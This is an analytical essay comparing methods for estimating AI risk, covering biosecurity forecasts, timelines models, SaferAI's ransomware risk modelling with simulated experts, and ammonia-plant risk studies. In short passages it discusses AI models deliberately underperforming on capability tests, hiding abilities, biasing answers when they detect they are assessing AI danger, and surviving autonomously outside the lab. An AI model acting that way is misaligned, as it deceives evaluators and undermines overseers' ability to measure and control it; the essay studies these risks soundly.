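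Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. A shared method therefore can't yet weight AI risk assessors by past skill, which is how weather forecasters weight their models. But this evidence is thin, because there were only 38 questions and many were about hydrogen, nuclear weapons or rare events that didn't happen. They may be a poor test of whatever skill matters for judging extinction. The next large batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

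### A risk estimate tied to a test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports forecasts that are easier to check. In the study, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. Participants then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI had reached certain test results by early 2026. One of these results was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory procedures. On that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

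Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

The two figures are consistent as long as the expert thought AI had at most a 20% chance of passing the test. Once AI had passed, the expert should have changed their estimate to about 1.5%, unless they had changed their mind about what the test meant.

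A conditional estimate is therefore a different kind of input from a free-standing prior. An expert who gives only the 0.3% isn't committed to any particular response to news, but one who gives both figures is committed in advance to multiplying the odds by about five if AI passes. Giving both also separates whether AI will pass, which anyone can check, from how dangerous the world is if it does, which remains a judgement. The expert's answer to the second question is still a prior, but a narrower one, while the experts soon turned out to be wrong about the first.

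Conditional estimates don't narrow disagreement by themselves. Two experts who both accept the factor of five will have odds that differ by the same ratio after the test as before it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, reports medians and the uncertainty around them, which don't show whether individual experts moved closer together.

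A later survey suggests that people may not revise their estimates as much as they said they would. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, questioned a new panel of 77 after o3 had matched the virologists. The panel's median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline and a fifth of what the earlier experts had said they would estimate once AI matched the virologists. The panels had different members, and the new definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but a broader definition should have raised the estimate. One possible explanation is that people find a test less alarming after AI has passed it and little else has changed.

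### What a laboratory trial changed

Parry and colleagues studied how people would respond to a better measurement. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, had given 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt several basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It let a randomly chosen half use AI models as well as the internet. Supporters of a common method want this kind of trial because it measures uplift directly.

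The panel's median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete three core tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists overestimated the novices most, and superforecasters came closest.

When 65 of the panel answered again three months later, knowing the results, 26 had lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the panel's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and Parry and colleagues describe the second range as "notably narrower". This is the clearest case here of estimates converging after an experiment. But the panel had also seen one another's forecasts, so some people may have moved towards the group, and twelve members didn't answer the second time.

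The trial was also less conclusive than "no uplift" suggests. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). That range makes a fivefold benefit from mid-2025 models implausible but is consistent with a doubling. Among people who stayed for the full eight weeks, those with AI did better at growing cells (80% versus 63%).

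*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a very different result on computer-based tasks, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. The 28% is above the virologists' average, though the novices and virologists may not have answered comparable questions. Two assessors who agree to take uplift from experiments could therefore use 4 or 0.79, depending on whether they think an attacker mainly lacks knowledge or manual skill. Both figures also go out of date quickly because the models keep improving.

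Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how an input like this fits into a whole risk model. His model has six inputs, including how many people have a relevant education, what share of them could make a virus, how many would try each year and how many people would die in an epidemic. If AI made laboratory work and attack planning substantially easier, his estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Six specialists and five superforecasters gave their own inputs for the same model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

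Those medians are close, perhaps partly because the reviewers were commenting on a report that contained Righetti's own numbers. The individual answers were much further apart, and in several cases two people's 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap. The reviewers' typical uncertainty also grew along the chain, from about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people to two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. Righetti considers the evidence strongest on how many people have the relevant background and how severe epidemics are, and weak on how many people would want to cause one, which tests of AI models can't measure.

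### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Institute's largest current project, a series of monthly surveys about AI. The same people take part each time: 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and the answers of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists did not differ systematically.

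Individuals disagreed much more than these groups did. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between forecasters and 49% from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

The groups have since moved closer still. In spring 2026 the panel was asked again how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 people who responded both times, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by more than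 half. Superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts do, with a median of 2047 against 2050. In 2022 superforecasters expected slower progress than experts on every AI measure in the table above, though this is a different panel and its experts were not chosen for being worried about AI.

In May and June 2026 the panel moved on to questions about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament.

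| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two figures in the last column are close to those from the tournament, in which superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI specialists 12%. This similarity is weak evidence that the 2022 dispute was about the speed of progress, because the same experts gave both of the new figures. Their estimate for 2100 was only five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while the sceptics and worried specialists of 2023 ended a factor of 167 apart on existential catastrophe. Even if the sceptics had been certain of slow progress and the worried group certain of rapid progress, a factor of five would account for less than a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

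Superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and the experts gave 62%. For the much larger catastrophe, the Institute quotes only the experts' medians, so we can't compare the groups on the question where they disagreed most in 2022.

### One timelines model, several sets of values

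The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is closer to a common method in the strict sense. It estimates when AI will reach certain milestones, and anyone can change its inputs. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, run the same code with different values. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group replaced Lifland's values with Kokotajlo's as the public default in January 2026 to reduce confusion. A visitor who left the settings alone would then have seen a different forecast from the same method.

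One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimated when this would arrive using METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. The inputs include how quickly the time horizon doubles and how long it must be to reach the milestone.

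New measurements led Kokotajlo and Lifland to forecast earlier dates but did not bring their forecasts closer together. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

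In April 2026 the 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. By rough arithmetic, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over ten doublings, or about 42 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 47 at Lifland's. Their disagreement about the doubling time therefore shifts the date by about five months, and Kokotajlo's change to the required horizon shifts it by about six. But 42 months from April 2026 is autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, so he must expect the doublings to speed up.

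Past measurements provide much less information about that input. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They also doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In response, they added two other ways to anchor the model, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

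Time-horizon measurements are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the best model's horizon at a 50% success rate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to METR running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. The top of the interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress if each doubling takes four months.

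The six forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converged in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues found this very surprising. All six now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI, in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had put his median date at around the end of 2028.

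This is real convergence, but among colleagues who discuss their forecasts and rely on the same rough estimate. Their view has also swung a good deal. The model they released in December 2025 forecast full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found measured progress running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

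Changing a model's structure also affects its estimates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model's median date for almost complete automation of AI research was late 2032, whereas the larger model's fast forecasts had superintelligence arriving by about mid-2031.

AI can now supply some of the inputs to a catastrophe model. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. But most of a catastrophe model's inputs are conditional, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers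 still need to test.

### Which inputs observation has narrowed

So far the convergence is mostly about what AI can do and when. Carlsmith's form lets us calculate how much agreement on timelines would narrow the reviewers' overall estimates. Their answers on timelines, his first step, ranged from 10% to over 99%, and by late 2026 a low answer is hard to defend. If every reviewer now answered 100% and kept their other five answers, the products of the six steps would range from 1.4% to 81%, instead of 0.4% to 69%, leaving out Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer as before. The ratio of highest to lowest would fall from about 170 to about 60. With Thorstad included, the ratio would stay in the millions.

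Complete agreement on timelines would therefore shrink that gap by about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about whether AI systems would seek power and whether people would stop them.

The leading crux from 2023 was whether METR or a similar group would find that models can survive on their own outside the laboratory. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research doesn't answer that question. Neither the tournament follow-up nor the panel's 2026 survey on risk revisited the question or followed up with the 22 people who had debated it, so these studies don't show whether any evaluator's findings since 2023 would count as a yes, or whether any of the 22 has updated their estimate.

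*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses two interviews in which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy took opposite positions on extinction. It traces their dispute mainly to whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops. Evidence could in principle resolve this factual disagreement, but evidence of greater capability doesn't. Thorstad expects a more capable model to understand better what people want, while a worried reader expects it to be harder to correct, even if they accept the same time horizon.

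Forecasts of society's response have a poor record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and an "age of the AI assistant" in 2026, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly didn't. One essay by an unusually good forecaster is a small sample, but it is consistent with that poor record.

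The boundary isn't clean, however. Uplift is a question about capability, and the two biology experiments produced incompatible results on it. Evidence about society has also changed some estimates. Several of the worried forecasters lowered theirs in 2023 because governments had begun to react. In the 2026 survey, the panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count under the wording of the panel's question because the models had already been released. A forecaster who expects governments to step in could still reasonably treat it as evidence, and a more pessimistic one could reply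 that the government acted only after the release.

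## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

A common method for estimating AI risk should have its best chance with cybercrime, because attacks happen every day and some leave records. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the most developed attempt so far at a common quantitative method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

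### From a test score to a sum of money

The first of the method's six steps is to choose which attacks to model. SaferAI sorted attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and how they work, which gave 560 possible combinations. It dropped the implausible ones, favoured kinds of attack with a long record, and settled on nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

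In the second step, they split each scenario into four factors and multiply them:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To take invented figures, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. SaferAI calculates the probability of a successful attack by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage, each conditional on the previous stage having worked. It takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and keeps only those whose failure would stop the attack.

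The third step is to set a baseline value for every input, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers used incident data and case studies, and a security specialist reviewed each baseline. To test how carefully one reviewer was reading, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring, but they tested only one person, and Murray and colleagues still worry that reviewers who see a finished model will stay close to its numbers.

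Fourth, the researchers looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two to measure what AI can do. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark from easy to hard and picked five from each.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the inputs. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve and that the attackers have full use of that model. They then estimate the input, such as the number of attackers or the chance that one stage succeeds. Five such estimates form a curve that relates test scores to values of the input. Anyone can later use the curve to find the value for a new AI model's score without going back to the experts. Like the biosecurity specialists who made conditional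 forecasts, these experts have committed in advance to how much a test result should count.

The last step combines the experts' answers. For each input, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values. In each run, they pick one expert at random, draw a value for every input from that expert's distributions and multiply the values together. Using one expert per run preserves the tendency of some experts to give high estimates for every input.

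This procedure combines the experts' disagreement and their individual uncertainty into a single distribution without pushing anyone towards agreement. The average of that distribution can be misleading. If eight experts expect $10 million of damage and a ninth expects $1 billion, the average is $120 million, twelve times what eight of the nine expect. Something similar may have happened in SaferAI's study, where the average of the human experts' results was above the range containing the middle half of them.

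### Nine experts and one scenario

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, in which a moderately skilled criminal group attacks a small business with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each expert had about 50 estimates to make, one for each of five benchmark tasks on each of ten inputs, all with ranges and written reasons. They did this twice, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds.

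The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. At that rate, all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, so the shortage of people who know both AI and cybersecurity was probably a bigger obstacle than money.

The cyber report's experts took part in two rounds with a discussion in between. Comparing the rounds could show whether discussion brings experts closer together, but the report's main text doesn't include that comparison.

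The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues think part of this is real uncertainty about what it would mean for criminals if AI could solve the hardest tasks. They also point out that a probability can't exceed 100%. If a stage already succeeds half the time, experts can estimate at most a doubling of its success rate, but their estimates of the increase in attackers could range from double to a hundredfold. The closer agreement on probabilities may therefore be due as much to this ceiling as to shared knowledge.

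The experts also varied in how well they allowed for being wrong. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' might be expected to give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert, 0.08 for another, and 0.38 on average. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for the easiest and the hardest task. Each of the nine experts supplies about a ninth of the simulation's results, so one person's mistake can affect the overall estimate.

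### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with a language model. It wrote descriptions of five fictional security specialists, gave each description to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked the model to make the estimates in that role. SaferAI also ran this procedure on the ransomware scenario to compare the model's estimates with those of the human experts.

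The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The two panels' estimates of total uplift differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

The table shows how moderate gaps in the inputs can produce a gap of that size. The human figures are invented. The simulated figures are 70% lower on each of the three quantities and 6% lower on each of seven attack stages. Together, the seven 6% reductions lower the overall probability of success by about a third.

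| Input | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 200 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 15 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 6.5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $1 billion | $17.6 million |

The two panels' totals differ by a factor of 57. The three quantities account for a factor of 37 and the seven stages of the attack for only about 1.5, so comparing the panels on the stages alone would miss most of the gap. This is close to the worst case, but the simulated experts would need to be only 54% lower on each quantity to produce a tenfold gap. Both panels start from the same baseline, so a gap in damage is also a gap in uplift.

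The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were accurate, because all five were the same language model with different instructions. Any error from the model's training will be in all five answers, and the spread among them comes only from their different instructions. Suppose the true number of attackers is 100 and the five answers are 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32. They agree to within 15%, but all are too low by a factor of more than three, and asking fifty more simulated experts would probably produce more answers near 30. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of the simulated experts may have been too similar. They also think these experts may systematically underestimate the total risk, though the nine humans could just as well have overestimated it, since nobody knows the true values.

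Another warning sign was that the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task, although the instructions said that an AI able to solve it could also solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, their answers also implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced expected damage. Some of their written reasons were substantive, such as that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from the shape of the ranges they gave.

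For quantities, SaferAI calculates an average from the fitted limits of the range and the best guess:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the baseline for some quantity has a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 109, its average is 25. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10 and expected damage falls by 60%.

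Other comparisons look better for simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which shares an author with SaferAI's cyber report, found that a simulated panel's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. If human panels differ that much, matching one of them isn't a demanding test, so this is weak evidence that a simulated panel does about as well as a human one.

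In their account of the 2026 expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues also worry that using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is circular, because the model is a product of the technology being assessed. A more capable model might detect that it is being used this way and bias its answers. Officials may also trust human judgement more than simulated judgement, even where the two are equally good.

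### Can experts pinpoint where they disagree?

SaferAI doesn't yet recommend using its exact numbers for decisions. It argues for publishing them because detailed estimates let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". The nine experts' answers give some support for this, since they show that the largest disagreements were about the number of attackers and the damage they would do. Better evidence on those two inputs would probably be more useful than another test of a single stage.

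However, agreeing on one input would not be enough to produce agreement on the total. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to a similar degree to the uncertainty in each scenario.

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader called Fabien suggested describing an AI model to security experts and asking them how much damage to expect in a year. SaferAI prefers narrower questions, partly because experts agree on them more easily. Fabien objected that if experts agree on the narrow facts but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the facts fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. For example, attacks might multiply once they become profitable, or companies might spend much more on defence once the losses become painful. The formula has no term for either effect, so the result reflects them only if an expert happens to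 think of them when estimating the number of attackers.

Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. They often interpret even those differently, and if asked only for the total, they might each have a different scenario in mind. He admitted that he didn't know whether the gain from asking narrow questions remains after the answers are multiplied. He also cited older research that supports splitting up estimates, including the experiment with business students, but that experiment averaged the component estimates, while SaferAI multiplies its own.

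Fabien's objection seems right, though limited. It suggests that under a common method, a dispute about the total may move either into the inputs, where everyone can see it, or into the structure of the formula, where the person who wrote the formula has already decided it. Asking the same experts for both the inputs and the total could distinguish the two cases. If the product of someone's inputs differs from the total they give directly, the formula probably leaves out something they think matters. For example, Kokotajlo's stated total was well above the product of his answers to Carlsmith's six questions. Krys said SaferAI would like to use both approaches but has lacked the time and money.

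John Halstead and Luca Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a more direct question. Its respondents estimated the chance that at least one worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to create such worms was widely available. The sample was small, and the study covers a different kind of attack, so it can't show whether direct questions would have given SaferAI a different answer.

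### The workshop's problems, applied to this case

Four SaferAI researchers co-wrote the workshop paper, so its list of open problems is partly their own. The lack of an agreed structure already affects estimates of cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach, which holds defences constant as AI improves, with a Bayesian network that includes defences and estimates the probability of crossing a threshold that would trigger government action. Two teams that agree on every fact about today's attackers could each use a different one of these frameworks correctly and still get different forecasts for next year.

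SaferAI also treats the inputs from any one expert as independent of each other, except that each stage is conditional on the one before. Murray and colleagues accept that more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to work. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a lot (3,000 attempts with a 20% success rate) or only a little (1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate). The expected number of successes is 310, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 220. Estimating the link between attempts and success rate would require another input, which experts might also judge badly.

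Nine scenarios can't include every kind of attack, and the workshop found no objective way to say how many would be enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating models like these as lower bounds on the total risk. This is doubtful for SaferAI's models, because other simplifications push the estimates up. Its researchers hold defences constant and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI, with no safeguards. The sum of the nine scenarios could therefore be too high or too low.

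Nobody has yet compared the models' results with real incidents. The workshop's participants proposed internal checks for use in the meantime, such as testing whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the values. These checks would detect an unstable model but not one that is consistently wrong.

The workshop's point about judgement matters most to the argument between supporters and critics. Neither of SaferAI's two benchmarks tests how well AI can deceive a company's employees, for example, so for attacks that depend on deception, experts have to guess from results on puzzles and software flaws. Jackson and colleagues describe expert elicitation as partly a substitute for better tests, and they warn that relying on it too much leaves the uncertainty to subjective judgement. In SaferAI's method, everyone uses the same benchmark score, but the experts'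 opinions shape the curve that converts it into a number of attackers or a sum of money. Critics of common methods would expect the disagreement to be about that curve. A better benchmark would help to the extent that it reduced how much experts have to guess.

### Bands and written assumptions

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues propose a framework that requires less precision. It gives assessors a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, and back from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions and uncertainties.

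Murray and colleagues explain that the bands are orders of magnitude wide, and that a table with ten risk levels combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The suggested formula for likelihood has only three factors: the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm.

Reporting estimates in bands can make them look closer without changing anyone's mind. If each band covers a factor of ten, assessors who believe 2% and 8% will both report "1% to 10%", while assessors at 9% and 11% will report different bands and appear to disagree. Large disagreements would still be visible, since Thorstad's 0.1% and Kokotajlo's 75% for alignment difficulty would be two or three bands apart.

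The written assumptions are probably more useful than the bands. A written assumption such as "defences stay as they are" shows readers something about the structure that no input value can, and it would answer part of Fabien's objection. SaferAI also collects written reasons from its experts, so the two approaches differ less here than their outputs suggest.

They differ more in how they look for risks. Wisakanto and colleagues search a system's features one category at a time, whereas SaferAI picks a few scenarios and studies them closely. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, consider the systematic search more thorough, while Murray and colleagues think it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A long list also gives assessors more chances to make different choices. Several teams would have to assess the same AI system separately to find out whether the framework reduces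 disagreement.

### From cybercrime to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to the other large-scale risks in the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of control, because these also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But Krys wrote in the comments that SaferAI is taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

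The cyber work suggests several reasons for the change. SaferAI's experts started from attacks that already happen and estimated how AI would change them. Loss of control has no such baseline because it can't happen without AI. New kinds of cyberattack pose the same problem. If nobody attempts one today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

The steps are also harder to agree on for loss of control. According to Jackson and colleagues, it has no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue, so each team would have to invent its own steps, as Carlsmith did.

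Test scores would also be less trustworthy in a loss-of-control scenario. The AI being tested is itself the actor people worry about, so it may have a reason to do badly on the test, whereas in the ransomware scenario the motives belong to the criminals. Murray and colleagues warn that if AI models hide their abilities, or testers fail to bring them out, every risk model that relies on the scores will underestimate the risk at the same time. They expect the probability of such a failure to matter more than any other input.

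The experts' closer agreement on probabilities is also unlikely to carry over to estimates of catastrophe risk. When a stage already succeeds fairly often, the 100% ceiling limits the ratio between two assessors' estimates, but no similar limit applies near zero. Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates from 0.1% to 90% for one input, alignment difficulty, which is a factor of 900.

Estimates of cybercrime risk should also eventually be easier to check than estimates of loss-of-control risk. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per group will rise enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If it didn't rise, that would count against the model. The check would still be difficult because AI keeps improving while the data come in, and investigators often can't tell which AI model, if any, the attackers used. But loss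 of control has no comparable series of events to check estimates against.

Some parts of the method don't depend on incident data and could still be useful for assessing loss of control. Assessors could say in advance how much a given test result would change each of their inputs, and whoever combined the answers could keep each person's answers together. This would record the disagreement but do little to reduce it.

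In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about both financial losses from cybercrime and a catastrophe that AI causes directly, so it may be possible to compare the two subjects using the same forecasters. If data narrow disagreement, individual forecasters should agree much more closely about cybercrime losses than about the catastrophe.

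## Several teams assess the same ammonia plant

SaferAI's experts each filled in values for a model that somebody else had built. In chemical safety, teams have separately analysed the same plant, each with its own methods, and then compared results. The plants in these exercises store ammonia, a toxic gas that factories keep as a liquid. European law requires operators of hazardous sites to submit a risk analysis, and some countries use the results to decide how close to a plant people may build homes. Disagreement between analysts therefore matters a good deal to residents and operators.

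The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran the first exercise from 1988 to 1990. Its *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) describes the plan. Teams from industry, government and research institutes would study an ammonia store with a sea terminal, pipelines and a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank. They would identify possible accidents, estimate how often each would happen and what harm it would do, and draw risk contours, which are lines on a map joining places where a person faces the same risk of being killed. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the consultancy Technica planned to analyse the plant twice with its own software, once quickly on the default settings and once with more carefully prepared data.

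The JRC expected 13 teams, and 11 took part. In *ASSURANCE*, Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall "very large differences" in the final results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory then coordinated a second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, to trace those causes more fully.

### Seven teams and eleven accidents

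ASSURANCE ran from May 1998 to April 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) is its final report. The seven teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. They received the same documents about a real ammonia plant, visited it once, and saw the answers to one another's questions. The organisers kept the plant anonymous by inventing its surroundings and weather. They also overstated the number of people nearby so that differences between the teams would show up.

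Each team first listed possible accidents in its own way. The lists differed in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. The teams then analysed eleven reference accidents as well as their own, using whatever failure data, computer models and toxicity figures they normally used.

Six teams estimated frequencies and nearly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. All six put the bursting of a delivery truck's tank last or close to last, and four put the failure of the ship's unloading arm at the top. The seventh team counted barriers, meaning the independent failures that would have to coincide before an accident could happen. It ranked the tank burst among the most likely accidents and the unloading arm failure among the least likely. A barrier count leaves out how reliable each barrier is, so this change of structure reversed a ranking that had stayed nearly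 the same despite very large disagreements about the inputs.

### Frequencies and contours

Those disagreements were sometimes very large. For an accident in which a truck breaks away from its unloading arm, the highest estimate was about once in 270 years and the lowest about once in 6.7 million years. One team gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents. Similarly, some of Carlsmith's reviewers gave higher probabilities than others at every step.

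The risk contours were closer together. Five teams produced comparable contours, and Lauridsen and colleagues calculated the radius of a circle with the same area as each contour enclosed. For a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year, the radius ranged from 125 m to 1,310 m. For 1 in a million, then the Dutch limit for new plants, it ranged from 820 m to 1,676 m, only a factor of two.

A large difference in estimated frequency produces a smaller difference in distance. On the teams' average figures, the two contours are about 560 m apart, so a team that multiplied all its frequencies by ten would only move its 1-in-100,000 line from roughly 600 m to 1,200 m. Comparing the spread of estimates in two fields therefore requires both to report the same kind of quantity.

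Teams could also draw similar contours from different inputs. Three of the five teams drew the 1-in-100,000 line between 530 m and 565 m, but their frequencies for the ship's unloading arm differed by a factor of about 1,200.

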